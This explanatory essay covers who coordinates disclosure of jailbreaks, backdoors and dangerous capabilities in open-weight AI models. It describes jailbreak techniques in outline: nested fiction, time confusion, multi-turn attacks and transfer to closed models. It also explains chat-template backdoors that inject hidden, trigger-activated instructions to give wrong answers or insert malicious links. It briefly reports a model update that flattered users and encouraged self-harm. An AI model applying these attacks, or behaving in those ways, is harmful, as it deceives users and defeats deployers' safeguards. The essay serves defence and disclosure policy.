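# Who coordinates the disclosure of dangerous flaws in open AI models that no vendor controls

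## How coordinated disclosure works, and what an open model lacks

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of handling a security flaw in software. Whoever finds the flaw tells the people who can repair it, keeps quiet while they work, and publishes when a repair exists or an agreed date arrives. The agreed silence is called an embargo. A coordinator is a third party that passes the report to everyone affected and arranges when to publish. The practice developed for products with a vendor, meaning a company or project that maintains the software, ships updates and can reach its users.

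An open-weight AI model has a developer but, after release, no vendor in that sense. Anyone can download and run its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek R1 are all open-weight models. Other people fine-tune, merge and compress these models and post the results under new names, and each derivative can inherit the original's flaws. Someone who discovers that a few sentences of text defeat a model's safeguards can report it to the developer, and the developer can train a better version, but this won't change the copies people have already downloaded.

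"Flaw" here covers more than programming mistakes. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A developer's decision that its model should refuse to help build weapons is a policy, so a prompt that defeats the refusal fits the definition.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Its basic rule, announced in October 2000, is to publish a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, 2000). The period can be shorter if attacks are already under way, or longer if the repair requires changes to a standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives the reasoning behind the rule, which is that without a dependable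 route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to make the vendor act. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), which records what the centre had learned, describes disclosure as a process in which participants keep asking what to do with their knowledge and who else needs it, until there is nothing left to do and no one else to tell.

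*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure as the de facto norm. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive gives part of the work to national incident response teams, which must contact everyone concerned, help people who report flaws, and negotiate timelines when a flaw affects several organisations. By July 2026, CERT/CC was also reviewing reports of flaws in AI systems, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

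### One ordinary bug, from report to advisory

Take an invented case. A student finds that a free photo viewer mishandles damaged image files, and that an attacker could build an image that takes over the computer of whoever opens it. If everything goes well, the case runs roughly as CERT/CC sets out in its ideal process:

1. The student writes to the viewer's vendor. This assumes that a vendor exists and that somebody there reads such mail, which CERT/CC often finds is not so.
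2. The vendor reproduces the bug, acknowledges the report and gives a date for the patch, and the student agrees to publish on the same day. Both sides have to agree on what the bug is.
3. The vendor writes the patch and the student may test it. This assumes that a repair is possible and that the vendor is the party able to make it.
4. The two exchange draft advisories, and the vendor or the student obtains a CVE number, a public identifier for the flaw.
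5. If other companies have built the viewer's image-reading code into their own products, the vendor may pass them the patch privately. It has to know who they are.
6. On the agreed day the vendor releases the patch, both sides publish, and users install it. This assumes that users hear the news and want the patch.

A coordinator is useful if the student gets no answer or discovers that thirty products use the same code. CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case (it turns down some valid ones because of low severity or lack of time), and tries to reach the vendor. The embargo typically lasts 45 days from that first attempt. During the embargo, CERT/CC warns downstream vendors, the companies that build on the affected code, and it circulates a draft a week or two before publication. The embargo depends on the student's goodwill, because the student still owns the information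 and may publish at any time.

Other communities set different deadlines. Linux distributors allow 14 days, while the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, allows 120. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI is changing vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 of the Initiative's advisories and found that the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest six weeks of data was 148 days, but that covers only 28 cases.

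Fixes mostly come before announcements. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that in 242 cases, or 78 per cent, the vendor released a fix and then disclosed the flaw itself, on average about 17 days later. This order is less reliable for code that other projects depend on. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages in the Maven repository, reports 106 vulnerabilities that a public database listed before a fixed version was released. Dependent projects waited weeks to months for a release they could install, in some cases while a finished repair was already in the source code.

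The assumptions in the list that matter most for AI models are that someone can issue a fix and that users will install it once they hear of it. CERT/CC distinguishes a product, such as Windows 11, from an instance, such as one server running Windows 11. Coordinated disclosure repairs the product, while deployers, the people and organisations that run the software, are responsible for repairing the instances. Windows instances receive fixes through updates from Microsoft, but a downloaded model file is an instance with no such update channel.

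### Six events and the best order for them

In 2021 Householder and Spring, both of CERT/CC, turned the process into a small formal model. It follows six events, which CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines in full. Each has a letter:

- **V**: the vendor learns of the flaw.
- **F**: a fix is ready. The vendor has it in hand, whether or not anyone else does.
- **D**: the fix is in place on the vulnerable systems.
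- **P**: the public learns of the flaw.
- **X**: an exploit is public, in enough detail for others to reproduce it.
- **A**: someone observes attacks that use the flaw.

Six events could occur in 720 orders, but three rules reduce these to the 70 listed in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*. First, a vendor must know of a flaw before it can fix it, and must have a fix before anyone can deploy it. Second, if the public learns of a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it immediately afterwards. Third, the public learns of a flaw at the latest when an exploit for it appears.

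The six events form 15 pairs, and cause and effect determines the order of three (V before F, V before D, F before D). Householder and Spring name a preferred order for each of the other twelve, and a case can satisfy any number of these preferences, from none to all twelve. The vendor should learn of the flaw before the public does, before an exploit appears and before attacks begin, because it cannot start on a fix until it knows. The fix should also be ready before those three events, because attackers learn whatever the public learns, and a public exploit lets people attack who could not have written one themselves. It is better still if the fix is already installed by then. The public should learn of the flaw before exploits or attacks appear, because system owners often have to install the fix themselves and can't do so if they don't know about it.

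The twelfth preference is for an exploit to become public before attacks begin. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* includes it because attackers have a larger advantage when the attacks come first. It is not a recommendation to publish exploits. Together, the preferences make V, F, D, P, X, A the best possible order and A, X, P, V, F, D the worst.

Some of the preferences are far harder to satisfy than others. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* estimates how often each would be met by chance if every permitted next event were equally likely at each step. The vendor would learn of the flaw before attacks 75 per cent of the time. A fix would be ready before the public knew of the flaw 11 per cent of the time, and in place before the public knew less than 4 per cent of the time. That last outcome depends heavily on who runs the software. A web service can patch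 its own servers and tell people later. Where customers install updates themselves, the vendor can prepare a fix on its own but can't put it in place. Somebody has to tell the customers first, and CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* treats getting the fix in place before the public knows as impossible.

The model is limited because it considers only the order of events, not the time between them. A fix that comes an hour before the exploit counts the same as one that comes a year before. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to a more varied set of measured cases and found generally less skilful disclosure than in the earlier single-vendor data.

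FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, wrote guidelines for cases with many vendors because earlier practice had concentrated on two parties, according to Security Magazine's *FIRST updates coordination principles for multi-party vulnerability coordination and disclosure*. In the CERT/CC model, each pairing of a vendor with a product has its own V, F and D, while P, X and A apply to the whole case. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* gives the example of five vendors who share a flaw, four with a fix ready and one without. Publishing exposes the fifth vendor's customers, but waiting keeps a finished fix from everyone else's. Coordinators seem to go with the majority by default, unless they know that the fifth vendor has most of the users or the most dangerous uses. Disclosure for a popular open-weight model is harder to coordinate because the model can have thousands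 of derivatives, many of them by people who have left no contact details.

### From the developer to the deployer

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still train and publish a corrected version, take down its own download page, change the licence for future versions, and update any service it runs itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than three million times a month, in the same way. The developer also cannot see what happens to downloaded copies, so it may never learn that somebody is misusing one.

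Most copies come from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people upload and download models. A hub can delete a model or attach a warning to its page. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), deletion significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but it does not stop a determined person from finding a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

Makers of derivatives can change their own versions however they like, but they inherit the original's flaws and can add new ones by accident. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A derivative built on corrected weights therefore needs retesting before anyone can call it fixed.

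The weights need an inference engine to run, which is the software that loads them and feeds them text. An engine is an ordinary program, so its maintainers can patch flaws in how it reads a file or assembles a prompt, but they cannot patch what the model has learned. Hosting companies run models on their own servers and sell access. They can swap in new weights, filter inputs and outputs, and cut off a customer, which puts them in much the same position as the web service that patches overnight. Deployers, who put the model into a product or run it inside an organisation, can do the same for their own installation. They can also switch off a filter that came with the weights, as can anyone else who holds them.

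Nobody in this chain can recall a copy of a model. The same is true of open source programs, and old versions of popular libraries stay in use for years. But a flaw in a library usually endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to update, and someone who maintains a modified version can usually copy over the few changed lines. New model weights are a new file of many billions of numbers, so the maker of a derivative generally has to repeat the fine-tuning on top of them, at some expense, and the derivative's users may not want the improvement.

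CERT/CC met a version of this problem in a notice about classifiers, AI systems that sort inputs into categories. All classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, proved vulnerable to inputs built to fool them. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* asks who should be told about such a flaw, since the inventors of gradient descent do not run the systems and no one has a list of those who do. It concludes that the vendor may not be best placed to fix some AI flaws. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* reports, from conversations with AI developers, that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean.

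### Three kinds of flaw and their remedies

A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Even reporting one can be difficult. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to do so. The developer can respond by training the model to resist the input and publishing new weights, and a host or deployer can add a filter outside the model. These remedies help when the attacker is using someone else's service, but they do little against an attacker who holds the weights, because that person can fine-tune the model instead of using a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid some safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have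 fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model or its files and that appears only when a trigger is present. Casper and colleagues argue that the long supply chain of open models makes this easier, because a file may pass through many people in several countries, any of whom can tamper with it. Of the three kinds of flaw, coordinated disclosure suits backdoors best, because the victim is the person running the file, who will want to be rid of it, and the remedies resemble those for ordinary software. The hub removes the bad file, its publisher or the original developer points to a clean one, and an engine's maintainers can close a route that the backdoor used. If the hidden behaviour is in the original weights, somebody has to retrain them, and every derivative is suspect in the meantime.

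A **dangerous capability** is an ability of the model itself, such as substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons. It fits the idea of a flaw least well, since the model may be working exactly as trained. The best remedies come before release. A developer can withhold the weights, offer limited access first and watch how people use the model, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. Such filtering has markedly reduced what some models know about biological threats, and one method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training took. But Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. No one knows how to filter out offensive hacking knowledge without also losing defensive knowledge, because the two overlap so much.

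After an open model is released, the options for dealing with a dangerous flaw are poor. Knowledge is hard to remove from a model that has learned it, and removing it from a new version leaves the old one unchanged. The remaining options are outside the model, such as patching the systems it could help to attack. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set the capability levels that trigger concern more conservatively than developers of closed models do, which seems right given these limits.

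### Corrected weights: an invented case

Suppose a developer, Alder, has published a model and receives a report of a jailbreak on day 0. Alder keeps the jailbreak secret and has corrected weights ready on day 30. On day 31 it deploys them in its own chat service. On day 45 it uploads them to a hub with an advisory. On day 47 a stranger posts a working attack prompt, and on day 65 companies notice people using the prompt against their products.

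P, X and A fall on the same days for everyone. The other three events depend on who holds the copy.

| Holder of a copy | What the holder does | Order of events | Preferences satisfied, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's own chat service | Runs the new weights from day 31 | V, F, D, P, X, A | 12 |
| Hosting company | Reads the advisory, swaps the file on day 46 | V, F, P, D, X, A | 11 |
| Insurer with the file on its own servers | Notices the advisory on day 70 and updates | V, F, P, X, A, D | 9 |
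| Maker of a legal-advice derivative | Learns on day 45, has a new version on day 75; users install it by day 90 | P, V, X, A, F, D | 5 |
| Users of a derivative whose maker has moved on | Wait for an update that never comes | P, X, A | none possible |
| Someone who has trained the refusals away | Ignores the new file | V, F, P, X, A | none possible |

The scoring stretches the model a little, because Householder and Spring score vendors and their products, and the insurer is only a deployer. The last two rows can't be scored, because a complete history in their model contains all six events and D never happens for these copies. The abandoned derivative also breaks the model's rule that a vendor learns of a flaw at the latest just after the public does, because nobody maintains it.

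Alder gets its perfect score on the one copy it runs itself, where its open model is in effect a closed one. Secrecy protected that service and gave Alder time to make a fix for everyone else. If Alder had also warned the hosting company on day 30 and given it the new file, that company could have satisfied all twelve preferences too. With the same warning and the same 30 days of work, the derivative's maker would have had a new version on day 60, before the attacks. If its users again took 15 days to install it, the order would be V, P, X, F, A, D, which satisfies seven preferences instead of the five in the table. However, Alder would need to know who these people are, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Uploading the new weights without an advisory would not help much, because the insurer would have no reason to switch and attackers could compare the two versions.

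The insurer and the hosting company want a jailbreak fixed because it lets outsiders abuse their services. If the flaw is a backdoor, even the person in the last row would want a clean file. With a dangerous capability, however, the person Alder worries about would want the flawed file. Alder could publish weights with less of the dangerous knowledge, and law-abiding holders might adopt them, but that person would keep the file from day 0 and would learn from the advisory what it can do.

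## Two jailbreaks reported to seven companies at once

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on most of the best-known chatbots with almost the same wording. Dave Kuszmar reported the first, called Inception, which places one fictional scene inside another. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which begins by asking the model how it should not reply.

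CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own. It was more concerned that the same text could defeat so many systems, which suggested a shared weakness. A finder who told only one company would have left the others exposed. But according to Gleave, the secrecy agreements in some companies' reporting programmes leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company. CERT/CC told seven companies, though not on the same day, and published on 25 April 2025.

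| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in CERT/CC's table | Open-weight language models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March | V3 and R1 |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None | Gemma, but not Gemini |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None | Several, including Mistral Large 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None | None since GPT-2 in 2019 |
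| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None | Llama |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None | Grok-1, an early version |

The first five companies had slightly longer than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, while X had little more than two weeks.

DeepSeek is the only company with a statement in the table. It investigated whether the example it received exposed the model's internal settings, and concluded that the model had made them up. It called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. DeepSeek thus accepted that someone had got past its safeguards, yet CERT/CC's table lists it as "Not Affected" by Inception. That label is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which covers any violation of a security policy.

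In the text above the table, however, CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the services vulnerable to both jailbreaks. It also lists Microsoft's Copilot, but Microsoft has no row in the table, so readers can't tell whether or when CERT/CC contacted the company. Under "Solution", CERT/CC writes that various vendors have provided statements and altered their services. The table has only one statement, in which DeepSeek mentions no specific change.

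The machine-readable version of the note is even more misleading. Organisations use such files to check automatically whether a flaw affects the products they run. In this one, CERT/CC lists only DeepSeek, as "known not affected", although the flaw's title names DeepSeek as one of the vulnerable services. A deployer who relied on the file would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek was unaffected. The other six companies, whose status is unknown, are missing, presumably because CERT/CC uses only two labels in these files, "known affected" and "known not affected".

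### Time Bandit, a case with one vendor

Kuszmar had been through this process once before. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025, VU#733789) describes Time Bandit, a jailbreak that confuses ChatGPT about which period of history it is in. Kuszmar found it in November 2024 and went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. OpenAI had referred Kuszmar to Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, but OpenAI's bounty programme excluded jailbreaks. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published on 30 January 2025, 45 days later.

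OpenAI was well placed to respond because it ran ChatGPT itself, so any change would reach every user at once, and because it had a filter outside the model. When CERT/CC tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt for breaching its usage policies but then answered it anyway. Companies can patch jailbreaks quickly by adjusting a filter without fully retraining the model, according to Quanta Magazine. Anthropic reported that one set of filters cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but people got past it during a week-long public test in February 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*.

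Even so, the embargo may not have produced a working fix. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, but SC Media reported that the news site BleepingComputer found the jailbreak still worked on the morning of publication.

As in the later case, the vendor table is incomplete. It has no statement from OpenAI, although CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson in the text of the note. CERT/CC revised the record in July 2026 but still gave no status for the product. So a blank in one of these tables doesn't prove that a company stayed silent, and some of the six companies without a statement in VU#667211 may have replied in another way.

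### Who was left out in April 2025

By then, all seven companies in VU#667211 except Anthropic had published the weights of at least one language model. DeepSeek had released V3 and R1, its best-known models. Meta had released its Llama models, and Mistral AI had released several models. Google kept Gemini closed but had published a separate family, Gemma. xAI had released Grok-1 in March 2024, but its Grok chatbot had since moved to newer, closed models. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019, but its next open-weight models, the gpt-oss pair, came out in August 2025, after the note, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

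CERT/CC's note named chat services but not the models or versions behind them. Someone running Llama on their own server could only guess that it would behave like Meta's assistant, though the guess would have been reasonable. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried other jailbreaks on a downloadable DeepSeek model and saw no reason to think the web version would respond differently. If anything, a downloaded copy is likely to be more vulnerable, because a company can add filters to its own service that do not come with the weights.

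The remedy was also for services. If Meta changed its assistant, the Llama files on other people's computers stayed the same. The table lists no hosting company, model hub or maker of a derivative, and CERT/CC gave no advice to people running copies. They learned of the flaw no earlier than the public, so they had none of the 17 to 50 days that the embargo gave the seven companies to prepare. A hosting company could have used that time to test its models and add a filter.

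It is hard to say how much that harmed them. CERT/CC described the jailbreaks only in outline, and attackers had alternatives. The Hacker News (2025) covered the note together with three other recent attacks on leading AI systems. Old jailbreaks also remain useful against models whose owners haven't dealt with them. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Kela got a well-known role-playing trick to work on Qwen 2.5-VL, one of Alibaba's open models, while many such methods no longer worked on ChatGPT.

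### If anyone can remove the refusals, does a jailbreak matter?

Some would say that leaving these people out did no harm. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train its refusals away or download a version with them already removed, so a jailbreak gives that person nothing new. On this view, neither keeping the jailbreak secret nor fixing it protects anyone.

This is right about people who run a model for their own purposes, but many people who attack an open model don't hold the copy they are attacking. Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot built on Llama on its website. A visitor can type to it but can't retrain it. If the visitor only wants a forbidden recipe, an uncensored model on a laptop will do just as well, so the jailbreak adds little danger. But if the chatbot can look up prescriptions or issue refunds, the visitor may want the access that only the pharmacy's copy has. Even a chatbot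 without such access can embarrass the pharmacy. The pharmacy therefore has good reason to want to know about the jailbreak, whatever other people do with their own copies.

A company that hosts an open model may be able to block a jailbreak. Kien Do of TrendAI Research tested one that abuses an optional feature of the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, blocks that feature, and none of Do's 420 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B there succeeded. In earlier research by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, the same kind of attack succeeded up to 77 per cent of the time against the same model. The two tests used different questions, but the main difference is that Bedrock stopped the attack before it reached the model. Popular inference engines for self-hosted models leave blocking the feature to the administrator, who first has to hear of the problem.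 NIST, the US standards agency, wants organisations that deploy AI to look for such jailbreaks themselves, before attackers find them.

### What Cisco found in eight open models

A deployer who adds no protection depends on whatever safety training came with the weights. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) measured how well that training holds up in eight open-weight models. The researchers work at Cisco, which sells AI security products, including the one they used for the tests.

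They first sent each model 1,024 prompts, drawn at random from a private collection, with no follow-up. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo hold conversations with each model, usually for five to ten turns. Each conversation had one of 96 harmful aims, such as extracting data or spreading misinformation, and followed one of five strategies, with GPT-3.5 Turbo adapting its messages to the replies. They counted a single prompt as successful if the reply broke the model's safety rules, and a conversation as successful if it achieved its aim.

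| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, single prompts succeeded 13 per cent of the time and conversations 64 per cent. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the developers' priorities. Meta tells developers to tailor safety to their own use, and Mistral AI acknowledges that Mistral Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms, so both companies leave deployers to defend the models.

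The exact percentages may be unreliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, also judged whether its own attacks had worked, and Cisco warns of false positives and negatives. Cisco reports 499 conversations in total across all the models, which is too few to produce its rates for each model and strategy if those rates are simple shares of conversations. Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest model tested, so some attacks may have failed because it couldn't do what the attacker wanted. The test included no closed models, so it can't show that open ones are worse. Closed models can be jailbroken too. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88 per cent.

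Even if the true rates are a good deal lower, the results weaken the case for secrecy about the most vulnerable models, for a different reason from the one above. When familiar strategies already work in four conversations out of five, hiding one more jailbreak does little to protect a deployer. Deployers need a warning that the model's own training isn't enough. For models that resist better, such as gpt-oss-20b, a new method would help attackers more, and a period of secrecy would be more useful if deployers could use it to prepare.

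### Jailbreaks that move from open models to closed ones

Jailbreaks found in open models can also work on closed ones, which further weakens the case for ignoring them. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, used open models to develop strings of text that defeat refusals, then tried the strings on closed chatbots. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the method could get nearly unlimited harmful information out of the leading ones. Its success varied greatly from model to model. The rates quoted in Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) include 53.6 per cent for GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent for Claude 2.

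An attacker who practises on an open model can inspect its internal calculations and make as many attempts as the hardware allows, without a company noticing or closing an account. The finished attack then needs only a few tries on the closed service. In *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop interview from September 2026, Matt Fredrikson, one of Zou's co-authors, was still explaining how jailbreaks found on small open models had carried straight over to frontier systems.

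Angell, Brinkmann and He later tried to predict when a jailbreak will carry over from one model to another in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, and another model scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of the ten scores, and the jailbreak counts as a success if the highest score is at least 0.5.

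They also measured how similarly the models represent prompts. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats as similar end up close together. For 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in one model and compared them with its 100 nearest neighbours in another. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links the two models share, divided by the number that appear in either. If every prompt had 60 of its 100 neighbours in common across the two models, the score would be 60/140, or about 0.43.

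The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. This made the two more alike, and attacks developed on the imitator worked better against the original. An attacker could try the same with a closed service, because the method requires only ordinary questions and answers. However, the experiments used only open models. The researchers also describe transfer in general as inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against heavily safety-trained targets.

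When a company publishes some models and keeps others closed, a jailbreak that works on an open model may be an early warning about the closed ones. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) tests attacks aimed at a group of models that handle both images and text. The researchers trained the attacks on open models and then used them on closed ones, where they succeeded more often than a baseline method. They treated two of the open models, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Zhipu AI's GLM family, as stand-ins for closed models by the same developers. Defenders might also use these shared weaknesses, and *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether small models could help protect larger ones that are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

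It is hard to predict whether a jailbreak will transfer from one model to another, so someone who finds one in an open model has to test it on other models, or ask a coordinator to, before deciding whom to tell. 0DIN (2026), which collects reports of AI flaws, lists one jailbreak as affecting 18 models, including open ones such as DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and closed ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. 0DIN dates the disclosure to July 2025 and the publication to April 2026, almost nine months later. Closed services could adjust their filters in that time, but a company running Llama 3.3 on its own servers could do so only if somebody warned it privately. 0DIN sells such warnings. According to its *Public Disclosures*, paying customers see reports hundreds of days early, and 777 of its 869 reports remain hidden from everyone else.

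## Hidden instructions in redistributed model files

Unlike a jailbreak, which a user types, hostile instructions can already be in a model file when someone downloads it, because the file holds more than weights.

A language model reads one continuous run of text, so a short program called the chat template marks which part came from the user, which part came from the chatbot's operator, and where the answer should start. The template is usually written in a language called Jinja2 and runs every time someone sends a message. Developers train each model on one layout, and a model that receives a different one may give worse answers or fail.

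Templates are distributed inside model files because of how people run models on their own machines. Developers typically publish weights at full precision, which makes the files too large for many computers. Other people compress the weights and repost them. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, estimates that compression makes a model 50 to 75 per cent smaller. The reposted models are mostly in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, vocabulary and template into a single file. A user downloads the file, opens it in a program such as LM Studio and starts typing.

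Anyone who reposts a model can edit its template. Because the template is a program, they can make it add an instruction only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user never sees the instruction, and the model treats it as coming from the operator, whose instructions it was trained to follow. This creates a backdoor without changing the model's weights, and the model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the phrase. Filtering users' messages doesn't help, because the template adds the instruction after the filter runs.

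### Pillar Security's two reports

Ariel Fogel works at Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, including one that detects such files. Fogel demonstrated the attack on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, using a template that made the model insert malicious code into web pages it wrote.

Fogel also found a weakness in Hugging Face's website. A repository there often holds the same model at several levels of compression, each in its own file with its own template, but the page displayed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the version most people download.

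| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 June | Pillar reports the attack to Hugging Face |
| 11 June | Hugging Face says it is investigating and asks for more information. Pillar explains how the website's display helps an attacker |
| 13 June | Hugging Face decides that this is not a vulnerability but a matter of how its site displays templates. It plans no immediate change, but will consider the point in future designs |
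| 20 June | Pillar reports the attack to LM Studio, which replies the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones |
| 9 July | Pillar publishes |

Pillar waited 33 days after its first report before going public, but got no fix. Its record lists no report to the makers of inference engines or to the people who repost models, so they had no chance to act during that time.

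Hugging Face has a reasonable case. Anyone can upload a model to the hub, and templates are meant to add text to prompts. Many companies edit them for good reasons, such as adding their own safety rules. A site that hosts software isn't defective because someone uploads a malicious program to it. An uploader who couldn't tamper with the template could also train bad behaviour into the weights, so a clean template wouldn't make a stranger's file safe.

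These arguments justify allowing odd templates on the hub better than they justify how the hub displays them. Even someone who inspected a template could read a clean one and download another, and only Hugging Face could correct that. Under CERT/CC's definition, a vulnerability can violate an implicit security policy, and visitors to a page surely expect it to describe the file they are downloading. This part of the problem was also well suited to coordinated disclosure, because one company controlled the website and one change would have reached every visitor.

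Developers of programs that open other people's files commonly take LM Studio's position. They include the maintainers of llama.cpp, the engine inside LM Studio and many similar programs. Their *Security Policy* advises people to run untrusted models in an isolated environment and does not treat the dangers of such models as vulnerabilities in the engine. A program has no way to determine whom its user trusts, and it would have difficulty detecting whether an unusual instruction is hostile.

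Fogel objects that users can't review templates they can't see. LM Studio loaded templates automatically, and its model browser did not show them. Isolation is also only a partial defense, since it protects the computer but doesn't stop the user from trusting a false answer or a malicious link. LM Studio could have displayed the template, or warned users when it differed from the developer's, without judging anyone's intentions.

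### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel's first demonstration used a single model. Pillar and Fujitsu Research then tested eighteen models from seven families for *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger, a polite request for precision. When the trigger was present, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

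Average accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent. In the other conditions it changed by about two percentage points on average and six at most. When the trigger is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so any difference is noise.

| Model | Accuracy with the original template | Accuracy with the altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
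| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.0% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 8B | 88.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

The errors were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the original template correctly answered a priest, but with the backdoor active it answered a doctor. Larger models in the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families did worse than smaller ones, probably because they follow instructions more faithfully, though Fogel and colleagues did not establish the cause. In a second test, the template instructed models to include a link chosen by the attacker. They did so 90 per cent of the time when the link was visible, and less often when they had to hide or encode it.

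The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed little, which is unsurprising because all four engines run the template before the model receives any input. Promptfoo, which keeps a database of flaws in AI models, lists all four as affected. But each engine was running a valid template correctly, so it is not obvious what its maintainers should fix.

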